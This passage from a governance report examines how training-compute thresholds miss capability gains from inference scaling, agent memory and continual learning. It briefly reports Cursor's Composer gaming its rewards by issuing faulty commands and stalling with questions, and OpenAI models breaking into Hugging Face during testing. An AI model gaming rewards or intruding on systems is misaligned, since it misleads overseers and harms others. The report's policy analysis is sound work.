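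Epoch AI's explanation was that OpenAI could gain more from extra post-training on a smaller base model than from another very large pre-training run. It expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, but for at least one generation, the stronger model came from the smaller run. Anthropic also disclosed that some of its frontier-advancing models in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, so GPT-5 was not the only exception.

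In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported that its internal measure of capability had been rising steadily and that its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company credited more compute and organisational investment, not a speed-up from AI-assisted research. This is evidence for the performance effect, since a rich developer used extra resources to raise the best performance available. It is weaker evidence for compute thresholds, because the account does not separate the compute used in Argon's final training run from the compute used to develop its methods.

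Development work can use more compute than the final training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and training and the rest to running models for users. Most of the $5 billion went to experiments, including tests of new methods and models that never reached the public, rather than to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released.

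A laboratory might run a thousand experiments of 10^24 operations each, then use what it learned to train a model with 9 × 10^25. It would have used more than 10^27 operations in total, which few rivals could afford, but the model would still be below the American threshold because the experiments do not count toward it. A test based on spending would measure this advantage better. A rival that learns the resulting method can skip most of the experiments, which also helps explain why followers catch up so cheaply.

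### Where a danger first appears and where most of the harm comes from

So far, new dangerous abilities have mostly appeared first in leading developers' models. Epoch AI reports that American developers have built every model at the frontier of its index since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a set of long hacking tasks that no publicly evaluated model could solve at the end of 2025. Closed models solved some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed later that year.

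A compute threshold is meant to identify these first appearances, but it can do so only if the leaders' new models exceed it, and being at the frontier no longer guarantees that they will. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have no public compute totals, so outsiders cannot tell whether they exceed the threshold.

Most of the harm may come later, from models other than the first to gain a dangerous ability. Suppose open models gain the ability six months after the leading models do, and society needs three years to build defences against it. A few companies control access for the first six months and can block users who misuse the ability, but anyone can download a model that has it for the remaining two and a half years. As AISI points out, users can remove an open model's safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

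Using such a model also takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett estimates that a model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 chips can run on only a few chips. The cost to an attacker can also be low. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

This sequence fits misuse better than accidents or loss of control. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during internal testing, without a malicious user and before any copy could spread. If a model's own behaviour is the danger, serious harm could come from the leading laboratory, and a rule that applies there before release could prevent it.

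For misuse, the main value of a threshold is early warning. If the law requires the first developer to test for a dangerous ability and report it, others can prepare before the followers catch up. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson call the period when the leaders are ahead a "governance window", in which rules for a few companies can still have a large effect. Pilz and colleagues suggest using this period to build defences with the leaders' stronger models, and to restrict things an attacker would still need, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA. They warn that defence may not be possible everywhere, especially in biology, where even a better model may not find a cure for what a weaker one helped to make.

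Lowering the threshold far enough to catch the followers would be difficult. A threshold just below the estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 would be about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the European figure, and the next efficient copy could still fall below it.

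## Computing spent when a model runs

Even a threshold low enough to cover DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 would count only the compute used to make a model. Users can get better results from a finished model by using more compute each time they run it, which AI researchers call inference scaling. This doesn't change the model's training compute, so a model below a legal threshold may perform like one above it.

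### How extra computation improves an answer

A language model with N active parameters needs about 2N operations to generate each token, a third of what each token takes in training. The number of operations per token is nearly the same for easy and hard problems, so a model has to generate more tokens to do more computation on a hard one.

Reasoning models do this by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. They can break a problem into parts, use earlier results in later steps and correct mistakes.

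A system can also make many separate attempts at a problem and choose one answer, with a benefit that depends on how well it chooses. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues compare a perfect checker with a majority vote. Suppose a model solves one problem on 60% of its attempts and another on 30%, and always gives the same wrong answer when it fails. With ten attempts at each problem and a perfect checker, its average success rate across the two problems is 98.6%. With a majority vote over very many attempts, it gets the first problem right and the second wrong, so the average is 50%. Repeated attempts therefore help most when a program can check the answer, as it often can in mathematics and coding.

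A team of agents combines these methods. One copy of the model divides a task among other copies, which work on their parts, use tools and check each other's results. The computing used is the total for all the copies, including any work the system throws away.

The table gives the cost of each method for a model with 10^11 active parameters, using invented token counts.

| Way of running the model | Tokens | Operations |
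|---|---|---|
| One short answer | 500 | 10^14 |
| One answer with long reasoning | 20,000 | 4 × 10^15 |
| 100 attempts with long reasoning | 2 million | 4 × 10^17 |
| 50 agents generating 2 million tokens each | 100 million | 2 × 10^19 |

These figures exclude the computation used for attention. In a model with 100 layers and an attention width of 10,000, Ellis-Mohr and colleagues' formula implies that attention doubles the computation needed for each new token when the text reaches 100,000 tokens.

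### When running a model takes more compute than training it

If this model trained on 10^13 tokens, its training took 6 × 10^24 operations, about 300,000 times as many as the team of agents in the table. But a popular model has many users. If it serves 10^13 tokens a day, it performs

2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^24 operations a day

and matches its training total in three days. After a year, running it has taken about 120 times as much compute as training it.

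Running models already used a lot of energy before reasoning models appeared. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite Google's figure that running models accounted for 60% of the company's machine-learning energy use from 2019 to 2021.

Developers can reduce the computing needed for each attempt by training smaller models on more text, which lets users run more attempts. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for the best model size when training and repeated attempts each have a fixed computing budget. Their budget for running the model would allow one attempt by a model with 70 billion parameters or 100 attempts by one with 700 million. The best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

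This result is based on 106 models with fewer than a billion parameters and eight simple tasks. Any correct attempt counted as a success, which assumes a perfect checker that can identify it. If the result holds for large models, two models trained with the same amount of computing could gain very different amounts from the same amount of computing when they run.

### What ten times more inference compute is worth

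Ellis-Mohr and colleagues proposed in 2025 that regulators combine both kinds of compute in one score:

score = a × log(C_training) + b × log(C_inference)

The weights a and b set how much a tenfold increase in each kind of compute adds to the score. If b/a is 0.7, for example, multiplying inference compute by ten raises the score as much as multiplying training compute by about five (10^0.7). Ellis-Mohr and colleagues call the score imperfect and do not give values for the weights.

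The figure of 0.7 is a rule of thumb from Ord (2025), *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. It means that ten times more inference compute helps as much as 10^0.7, or about 5, times more training compute. The rule is based on earlier studies, including one of board games, which suggested that the equivalent is often between 3 and 10 times. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold, and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with 10^26.8, which is above the American threshold.

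Before reasoning models existed, researchers tried to express such gains in terms of training compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines the compute-equivalent gain of a technique as C′/C, where C is the compute used to train the model and C′ is the training compute that would have been needed to get the same score without the technique. Three of the paper's examples appear below, with the value of b/a that each implies.

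| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Increase in running cost | Implied b/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 | 10 times | 0.95 |
| A trained checker choosing among 100 answers | Over 26 | 200 times | 0.6 |
| An agent program for coding (LATS) | Over 10 | About 80 times | 0.5 |

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and many of their figures are lower limits taken from other papers. They found gains that the weighted sum would miss completely. On some tests, teaching a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine improved its results as much as using over 20 times more training compute would have, without increasing the computing needed to run it.

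Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* later examined the first reasoning models, comparing OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The compute-equivalent gain on science and maths tests was around 10, with estimates from 1 to 100. About half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from training the model to reason, and the rest from letting it think for longer. Longer thinking therefore improved results roughly as much as tripling the training compute, but used 10 to 20 times as many tokens, which puts b/a at only 0.4 to 0.5. Epoch AI had to guess which models were built on which, and stresses that the estimates are very uncertain.

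*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) uses benchmark results from many developers. Models trained with around 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on the GPQA Diamond science questions, while those trained with around 10^25 needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would match Ord's rule, but the two token counts differ by a factor of about 14, which is only about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

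The comparison is also in tokens, and each token takes fewer operations in a smaller model. If the models with more training had about three times as many parameters, as they would under the usual balance of parameters and text, the smaller models needed less than five times as many operations as the larger ones. In that case, b/a would be about 1.5.

These measurements suggest values from 0.4 to 1.5. A hundredfold increase in inference compute would have the same effect as multiplying training compute by about 6 at the low end and by 1,000 at the high end. This range is too wide for a legal formula with fixed weights.

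The weighted sum also has no upper limit, whereas real gains level off. Ruiloba Portilla found such plateaus in every period studied, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. He concludes that training thresholds remain useful. He wrote the analysis on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty relies on such thresholds. On most of the benchmarks, however, newer models plateau at a higher number of tokens than older ones.

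The gains also vary by task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked. A single value of b/a would therefore be wrong for many tasks even if researchers could measure the average precisely.

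### Who spends the inference compute

Ord argues that inference scaling has different effects depending on whether users spend the compute or a laboratory spends it to train the next model.

When a model performs better by using more compute as it runs, users pay for the improvement on every task. If each task takes 100 times as much compute, a developer's chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model, so a powerful new system spreads more slowly. Stolen or freely downloaded weights are also less useful to someone who can't afford that much compute. But running a model is easier to divide among several data centres than training one, so governments would learn less by monitoring the largest centres.

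The cost is less of a barrier to someone who needs only a few answers. Ord imagines a user using 100,000 times the normal amount of compute on a few important tasks. In 2025, most techniques would have stopped improving results long before that point, although OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

The cost barrier may also be short-lived. Ord later argued that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs, so users pay for the gain every time they run the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the cost of any given capability falls quickly and that there is little data on reinforcement learning. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad index falls 73-fold a year, although the estimate varies greatly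 with the method. At that rate, a task that costs $100,000 today would cost about $1,400 in a year.

A laboratory can instead use inference compute to make a better model. Ord gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. Its neural network could evaluate a position in one pass, but a search that ran the network thousands of times found better moves. DeepMind trained the network to predict the results of the search, which made the next search stronger, and repeated the process. After 40 days, the program had a rating of 5,185 with search, far above any human player. Without search, the network still reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

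A laboratory could try the same with a language model by having it reason at length, keeping the best answers and training a new model to produce them without the long reasoning. The laboratory does the long reasoning once, and every user then gets a stronger model that takes no more computing than usual to run. Ord doesn't know whether this would work well outside fields with checkable answers, or how soon the gains would level off. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the necessary conditions exist but can't tell from public data whether laboratories are doing it.

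Training thresholds work better in this case, because at least some of the inference counts toward the training total. Ord worries that duties under the EU AI Act begin only at release, so a laboratory could improve its internal models for a long time without the public or lawmakers knowing. This gap may have narrowed. SB 53 requires risk summaries that give California some information about internal use, and according to a legal analysis that Ansari cites, the EU Act covers internal systems with only narrow exceptions.

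### What regulators could measure

Ansari's September 2026 study, *Beyond Training*, found that the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's non-statutory code impose no duties based on inference compute. The American state laws, which the study does not review, also count only operations that train or modify a model.

The study rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the running of models. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial services. Cloud providers count the tokens in each request, including reasoning tokens, because they charge for them. They also identify customers, limit how fast each one can use a model, and suspend accounts. Other measures are further off. Secure hardware can prove which model produced an answer, but providers don't yet offer it through their model services. Mathematical proofs could show the same thing, but they take far too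 much computation for large models.

These ratings show only that the tools exist, and a determined opponent might still get around them. None of the twenty tools is adequate against a government that runs models on its own machines, and a model on a private computer may have no outside monitoring. Inspecting individual requests, which Ansari compares to surveillance of communications, also raises privacy problems that measuring a training run's compute does not.

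*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) proposes that cloud companies track when the inference compute spent on a model passes some level above its training total. It acknowledges that this is more intrusive than looking for large training runs, because the companies must learn something about what the compute is for.

If the total covers all users, it mostly measures the model's popularity. The model in the earlier example passes its training total in three days of ordinary service, even though no user gets an unusually good answer. Ten million people using a million tokens a day each produce the same total as 1,000 people using ten billion each, which is 10^13 tokens a day. But someone in the second group can use 10,000 times as much computing on a problem.

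If a limit applies to the computing used by a single customer, setting it near the training total makes it much too high. According to Ansari, one of Anthropic's standard customer tiers allows up to 10 million input tokens a minute. A customer sending that many tokens to the example model around the clock would use about 3 × 10^21 operations a day and would need almost six years to match the model's training total.

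A limit would therefore have to apply to each task, and a regulator would need to decide which computation belongs to which task. The count would have to include failed attempts, checking and the work of every agent, even if the user spread them over several accounts or cloud companies. It would also have to convert tokens into operations, since a large model uses more operations per token than a small one. Notes saved from earlier tasks would complicate the count further, because they let a system reuse earlier work.

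Models use more compute partly because people give them larger tasks, as Greenblatt (2026) points out in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. An agent that translates 1,000 documents may use 1,000 times as many tokens as one that translates a single document, without being any more capable. Greenblatt suggests comparing the cost of running the model with what a human would charge for the same work. A regulator could use that comparison to distinguish large jobs from unusually intensive effort on one problem, but it would need an estimate of the human cost for every kind of task.

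Allowing for inference before release is simpler. Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, with precautions that begin before a model reaches a level known to be dangerous. A compute threshold can include a similar buffer. If users can usefully spend 100 times the normal inference compute and b/a is 0.7, the threshold has to be 25 times lower, so 10^26 becomes 4 × 10^24.

Ord suggests a narrower version that keeps the threshold at 10^26 but adds a lower one, such as 10^24, for models trained to make good use of long inference. The lower threshold would exempt older models without that training, but it would cover most new reasoning models above 10^24, including many that nobody uses for long inference.

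## Capability gained from memory and retrieval without changing the weights

When a model reasons at length about a problem, that work is lost at the end of the task unless the system saves it. Many AI agents now save what they learn as notes outside the model and read them when a similar task comes up. These agents can improve over weeks of use while their weights, and therefore their training compute, stay the same.

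### How a system learns with fixed weights

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe a simple version of the process:

1. A search program converts the new task into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares it with the stored notes and picks the closest matches.
2. The system adds those notes to the model's input.
3. The model attempts the task, for example by clicking through a website.
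4. A language model reads the record of the attempt and judges whether it succeeded.
5. The system writes a few short lessons from the attempt, including warnings if it failed, and adds them to the store.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, express the effect of such a memory as a formula:

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c)

Here π is the probability that an agent with memory M takes action a in situation s. The sum runs over all stored cases c, μ is the probability that the search picks a given case, and p is the probability that the model takes the action after reading it. The language model's training fixes p, but the agent's behaviour still changes as M grows and the search improves. If the model acts correctly 80% of the time after reading a relevant case and 30% of the time otherwise, a search that finds a relevant case half the time gives a success rate of 55%.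 If the search finds one 90% of the time, the rate rises to 75%.

Some models look up facts in a separate database. An early example is RETRO, which Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2022. RETRO searched a database of 2 trillion tokens while predicting text. It had 25 times fewer parameters than GPT-3 but performed about as well on a standard text collection. Training a model with 25 times fewer parameters on the same amount of text takes roughly 25 times less compute, not counting the search. DeepMind had trained RETRO to use a database, but could change the database's text without training the model again.

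Other memory stores hold notes about a user or project. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model on questions about a user's past conversations. The model answered 9% of the questions correctly when it could not see the conversations and 72% when it could search them. This large gain came from giving the model information it had lacked.

A library of reusable skills matters more for regulation because it records how to do things. It might contain working code, a procedure for using a type of website or a warning about a common mistake.

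Most deployed agents keep such knowledge outside the weights. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), knowledge in the weights is hard to inspect or delete and expensive to update.

### How much memory helps

Ouyang and colleagues tested their system on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. Memory raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent had no answer key, and on the shopping tasks the model that judged its attempts was right only 73% of the time. Memory also made repeated attempts more useful. Making five attempts at each shopping task raised the success rate from 49.7% to 55.1% with memory, but only from 39.0% to 42.2% without it.

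Larger gains came from a method that keeps a detailed "playbook" and edits its entries individually. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested it on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate everyday apps. DeepSeek-V3.1's average score rose from 42.4% to 59.5% after the agent practised on separate tasks and then kept learning during the test, without access to correct answers.

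Building such a playbook takes very little computing. In a shorter version of the process, the system read and wrote about 40 million tokens while practising on 90 tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 37 billion active parameters, so this took about

2 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 4 × 10^7 ≈ 3 × 10^18 FLOP

or roughly a millionth of the pre-training compute of DeepSeek-V3, the model it builds on.

*SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 346 rounds of office work spread over 30 simulated workdays. It ran each model in the same agent programs with memory off and with several kinds of memory. Every memory system beat the version without one. In the Claude Code program, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48.6% without memory and 74.0% with the best memory system. The much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 69.7% with memory, more than any of the ten models scored in that program without it. However, the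 benchmark centres on five procedural rules, so much of the gain may come from remembering those rules.

Memory can also speed up AI development. In *Engram*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) gave an agent at Meta access to records of its earlier attempts to tune advertising models. The agent needed 47% fewer trials to match the result that an agent without memory reached in 32 trials.

### Memory compared with further training

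In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared memory with weight updates on the same 109 tasks. They gave a 9-billion-parameter model related tasks one after another, in five different orders, and scored it on each task before it could learn from that task. A higher score therefore had to come from experience with earlier tasks. The memory system simply put records of past successful attempts into the model's input until the space ran out. The table gives success rates in percent.

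| Tasks | No learning | Memory | Reinforcement learning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a Python library | 13.4 | 33.4 | 21.8 | 37.6 |
| Managing files through apps | 57.7 | 78.2 | 61.3 | 74.5 |
| Measuring things in a simulated laboratory | 15.6 | 53.2 | 31.8 | 58.1 |
| Repairing database queries | 28.5 | 32.7 | 33.1 | 36.3 |
| Average | 28.8 | 49.4 | 37.0 | 51.6 |

Memory alone raised the average by about 21 points, and reinforcement learning raised it by about 8. A second way of updating the weights, in which the model learned from a copy of itself that had seen the feedback, slightly lowered the average. The result might differ for a larger model or a much longer series of tasks. On the database tasks, whose series was twice as long as the others, reinforcement learning did about as well as memory.

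*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) compared the two approaches on tasks harder than those used in training. Fine-tuned models often failed badly, but those fine-tuned to use retrieved experience generally did best.

### Where memory fails

Some of these gains shrink or disappear under other conditions. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built series of tasks in six fields, such as forecasting disease outbreaks and querying an unfamiliar database, and measured

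gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a plain record of its earlier work, achieved 25.4% of the possible gain. With GPT-5.4, the playbook method that did well on AppWorld achieved only 8.6%. A plain record achieved 20.1% with the same model at less than a third of the cost. Some agents held on to early mistakes despite feedback that their answers were wrong. Halfway through the database series, the tables changed and part of what the agents had learned became false.

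Elaborate memory systems often perform worse than a plain search of the original records. He et al. compared eleven memory systems with plain search, using three models and three benchmarks, and the memory systems did better in only nine of the 99 comparisons. Some had lost facts when they summarised the records, and others had kept the facts but split or reworded them so that the search missed them.

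Rewriting the whole store is especially risky. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that cut its notes from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single step. Its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored without notes.

The benefit of memory also depends on feedback. On a test of labelling financial documents, the model alone scored 70.7%, but the playbook method scored 67.3% when it had to learn without correct answers. Occasional bad lessons did less damage. With correct answers available, the method still scored 76.1% when Zhang and colleagues added harmful lessons at every fifth step, and it fell below the model alone only when they added them at every step.

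Stored experience does not always help with new kinds of task. Zhou and colleagues found that stored cases added 4.7 to 9.6 points on unfamiliar research questions, but in Ouyang and colleagues' tests, a rival method that stored only successful routines lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on tasks spanning several websites from 10.3% to 3.4%. There were only 29 such tasks, so the drop was from three successes to one.

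If memory helped stronger models less, the problem for compute thresholds would shrink over time, but the evidence is mixed. In Asawa and colleagues' tests with plain records, Gemini 3 Flash gained more than the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Sonnet 4.6 gained more than Opus 4.7. But on the standard AppWorld tasks, the playbook added 11.6 points for GPT-5.1 and about 8 for DeepSeek-V3.1, which started from a slightly lower score.

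### Two copies with the same legal total

Take the earlier example of a model with 10^11 active parameters and a training total of 6 × 10^24 operations. A company installs a copy, which reads and writes 10 million tokens on each of 250 working days and saves what it learns. A year later, the company installs a second copy with an empty store. The older copy's work has taken

2 × 10^11 × 10^7 × 250 = 5 × 10^20 operations

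but none of them trained the model. Both copies have identical weights and a legal total of 6 × 10^24. If the older copy has learned as much as Opus 4.8 did in the simulated month, it may complete three-quarters of the company's tasks while the new one completes half.

The laws' wording gives little basis for treating the copies differently. California counts modifications to the model itself, but saved notes change the system around it. The European count might include a skill library that the developer builds before release and ships with the model, but not what a customer's copy learns afterwards.

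Researchers sometimes describe this kind of learning as training. *Learning on the Job* (2026), for example, treats an agent's memory as "trainable external state". Even if a court accepted that description, the older copy's total training compute would rise by less than 0.01%. Counting memory as training would therefore hardly ever move a model across a threshold.

The current rules can also leave out the operations used for the more effective of two ways of learning. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' comparison, building a memory worked better than reinforcement learning. California's wording would count the operations used for reinforcement learning if the developer did the work, but not those used to build the memory.

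Monitoring data centres would not solve this problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But an agent that is building a memory is running a model, not training one, so it would not show the signs of training.

### Whether the gap matters

The gap is probably harmless when an assistant remembers facts about a user or a company's house rules. Remembering how an office names its files does not make it better at helping someone build a weapon. More training compute would not have taught it those rules, so converting the improvement into a compute-equivalent gain would be misleading.

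Skill libraries are a more serious concern. None of these experiments tested dangerous abilities, but memory works best when tasks are similar and feedback is quick, and both conditions occur in hacking. Attacks on similar systems have much in common, and an attacker can often tell at once whether a step worked. An agent could save each working method, and its owner could copy the library to thousands of other agents. In biology, feedback from experiments is slower and less reliable, which should make learning from experience harder. But a document store could supply information that a developer had deliberately left out of the training data.

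Neither concern justifies lowering a compute threshold by a fixed amount, because the capability gain varies widely between tasks and memory systems. Regulators should ask whether a model that passes a safety test with an empty memory store would still pass after saving experience from practice.

A regulator could find out by testing the whole system. Jung and colleagues conclude that developers should evaluate the model together with its memory and the program that connects them. A tester could measure the agent's dangerous abilities with an empty memory, give it a fixed amount of practice on related tasks, and then measure them again. The practice set would have to exclude the final test tasks, or the agent could look up the answers in its memory. The score after practice would show whether the system had reached a dangerous level, and the change in score would show whether it was enough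 to test new copies with empty memories.

Such a test does not have to take long. Jung and colleagues skip the idle time between tasks, so simulating 40 calendar days of work took a median of 5.9 hours. At that rate, simulating a year would take a little over two days.

Customers' own stored memories would be harder to test, because they are often private and change every day. A result may also stop being valid when the customer switches to a new model. He and colleagues found that changing the model that reads the notes affected many memory systems more than it affected a plain search. A regulator could realistically test a few standard practice programmes before release and require the developer to repeat the tests when it changes the model or the memory system.

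*From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes systems that collect experience as text and periodically train the model's weights on it. If the developer does this training, California's count includes the operations used for it, but still excludes those used to gather the experience.

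## Counting compute when training never ends

A developer can also keep training a model after release, using data from its use. The count of training operations is then never final, so whoever applies a compute threshold has to decide when the count starts, which operations it includes and whether old ones ever drop out.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^11 active parameters on 5 × 10^13 tokens, which takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and then uses 10^23 FLOP a day to update it. The updates add a third of the original compute in 100 days, and the total passes 10^26 FLOP after 700 days. Each day's updates use about 0.3% as much compute as the original run.

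### Retraining on users' reactions

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI models. One of them, Composer, is an agent that writes and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company retrains it while people are using it:

1. The current version works for users, and the editor records how they react, for example whether they keep an edit or send a complaint.
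2. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the reactions into rewards.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts all the weights.
4. Cursor tests the new version for signs that it has got worse and, if the results are good, releases it.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Speed matters because the method works best when the model learns from its own recent answers rather than an older version's.

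In a comparison between groups of users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after this training. Dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and response times by 10.3%. These improvements are useful but small, and a faster response is not a new ability. Cursor had earlier used the technique on Tab, its model for suggesting the next edit, and reported that the retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

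Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its rewards. Cursor at first threw away examples in which the model issued a faulty tool command, so Composer began avoiding bad scores by issuing faulty commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

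Jackson and colleagues give no compute figure for a cycle. For illustration, a model with 3 × 10^10 active parameters that trained on 5 billion tokens per cycle would use

6 × 3 × 10^10 × 5 × 10^9 = 9 × 10^20 FLOP

or about 1.6 × 10^24 in a year of five-hour cycles. The developer in the example, at 10^23 a day, spends more than 20 times as much.

### Models that edit themselves

Cursor's engineers decide what Composer learns from, but in SEAL, which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT introduced in 2025, the model writes its own training material. It writes down implications of a passage, and the system fine-tunes a copy of the model on them and tests the copy. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for material that produced better copies. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 47.0% of questions about passages it could no longer see, compared with 33.5% after training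 on the passages alone. But its accuracy on earlier passages fell as it trained on new ones, and training and testing each trial copy took 30 to 45 seconds.

Google's Nested Learning, also from 2025, changes the architecture. In an ordinary transformer, attention responds to every new token, but the weights stay fixed after training. Nested Learning introduces a model called Hope, whose blocks of weights update at different speeds so that slow blocks can keep what fast ones overwrite. The largest version tested had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. That takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the European threshold, so the results are weak evidence of how the design would behave in a leading model.

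If the design does work at scale, running a model and training it become the same activity. Suppose that 2.5% of the example model's weights update on every token, and that the model serves 10^13 tokens a day. At about 4 operations per weight for each token, the updates take

4 × 2.5 × 10^9 × 10^13 = 10^23 operations a day

without any separate training run.

### Forgetting and other obstacles

When a model learns something new, the changes to its weights can damage what it learned earlier. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured this by writing twenty invented facts, one after another, into a model with 4 billion parameters. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C.

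After training that repeated a statement of each fact, the final model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts. With 24 varied examples per fact, such as rewordings and consequences, it answered 46% correctly. With three forms of distillation, it answered between 13% and 31% correctly. A technique meant to stop successive updates from interfering with each other made no clear difference.

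Whether a model retained a fact depended mainly on how the later facts were trained. In a test with one fact followed by ten others, using varied examples for the later facts raised retention of the first by about 38 percentage points, while using them for the first fact had no clear effect. An update without varied examples can therefore make a model forget a fact, even one it learned from varied examples.

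The model retained traces of some facts it seemed to have forgotten. In 54 cases where it failed every question about a fact, it still gave the statement of that fact a higher probability than it had before learning the fact. The median share of the original increase that remained was 69%. Testers should therefore be cautious about concluding that a model has lost a dangerous ability because it no longer shows it.

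The original model answered 91% of the questions when the fact was in its prompt, though the marking was more lenient. This is a strong practical reason to store new facts as notes outside the weights.

Users' reactions are also ambiguous. Someone who complains that an answer is too long may always want short answers, or may want them only for that kind of question. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) treats this ambiguity as a central difficulty, since one reaction can imply several changes that suit different situations, or give no reliable basis for any lasting change.

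Frequent updates also make test results go out of date. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning after release is the loss of certification, because benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one version of the weights. It proposes a way for a model to keep learning while the released file stays the same. That might preserve the approvals on paper, but the model's behaviour could change without an inspector finding any difference between its file and the approved one.

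### What enters the European total

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain detailed rules for counting training compute. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and the developer has to estimate the cumulative training compute before that run starts. The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

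| The developer counts | The developer can leave out |
|---|---|
| All work that directly changes the weights | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples it discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any other weights that it merges into the model or starts from | Training the teacher model in distillation |
| | Training helper models, such as those that score answers |
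| | Experiments that help only through what human researchers learn from them |

If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. The estimate can be off by up to 30%.

Self-editing models are hard to place in either column. SEAL fine-tunes many trial copies and discards most of them. The discarded copies resemble failed experiments, but the model learns from the failures, so under the general rule the developer should probably count the compute used for them.

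It is less clear whether updates made after release count toward a model's cumulative compute. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the law, describes the total as compute used "prior to deployment". Read literally, that would exclude every later update. Yet the Commission tells developers whose estimates fall below the threshold to monitor their compute throughout the model's life, including after release, and to notify it if the total crosses 10^25. The two are consistent if each update counts as compute used before the updated version is deployed, though a company could contest that reading in court.

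Counting updates does not change whether the example model is covered, because it started above 10^25. But a model released at 8 × 10^24 that gained 10^22 a day would cross the European threshold after 200 days only if updates count.

### Whether an updated model is a new model

The Commission treats all later work on a model by its original developer, or on the developer's behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle, so giving an update a new name does not restart the compute count. The example model is the same model on day 700 as on day 1, and hundreds of versions of Composer from one pre-training run would also be one model.

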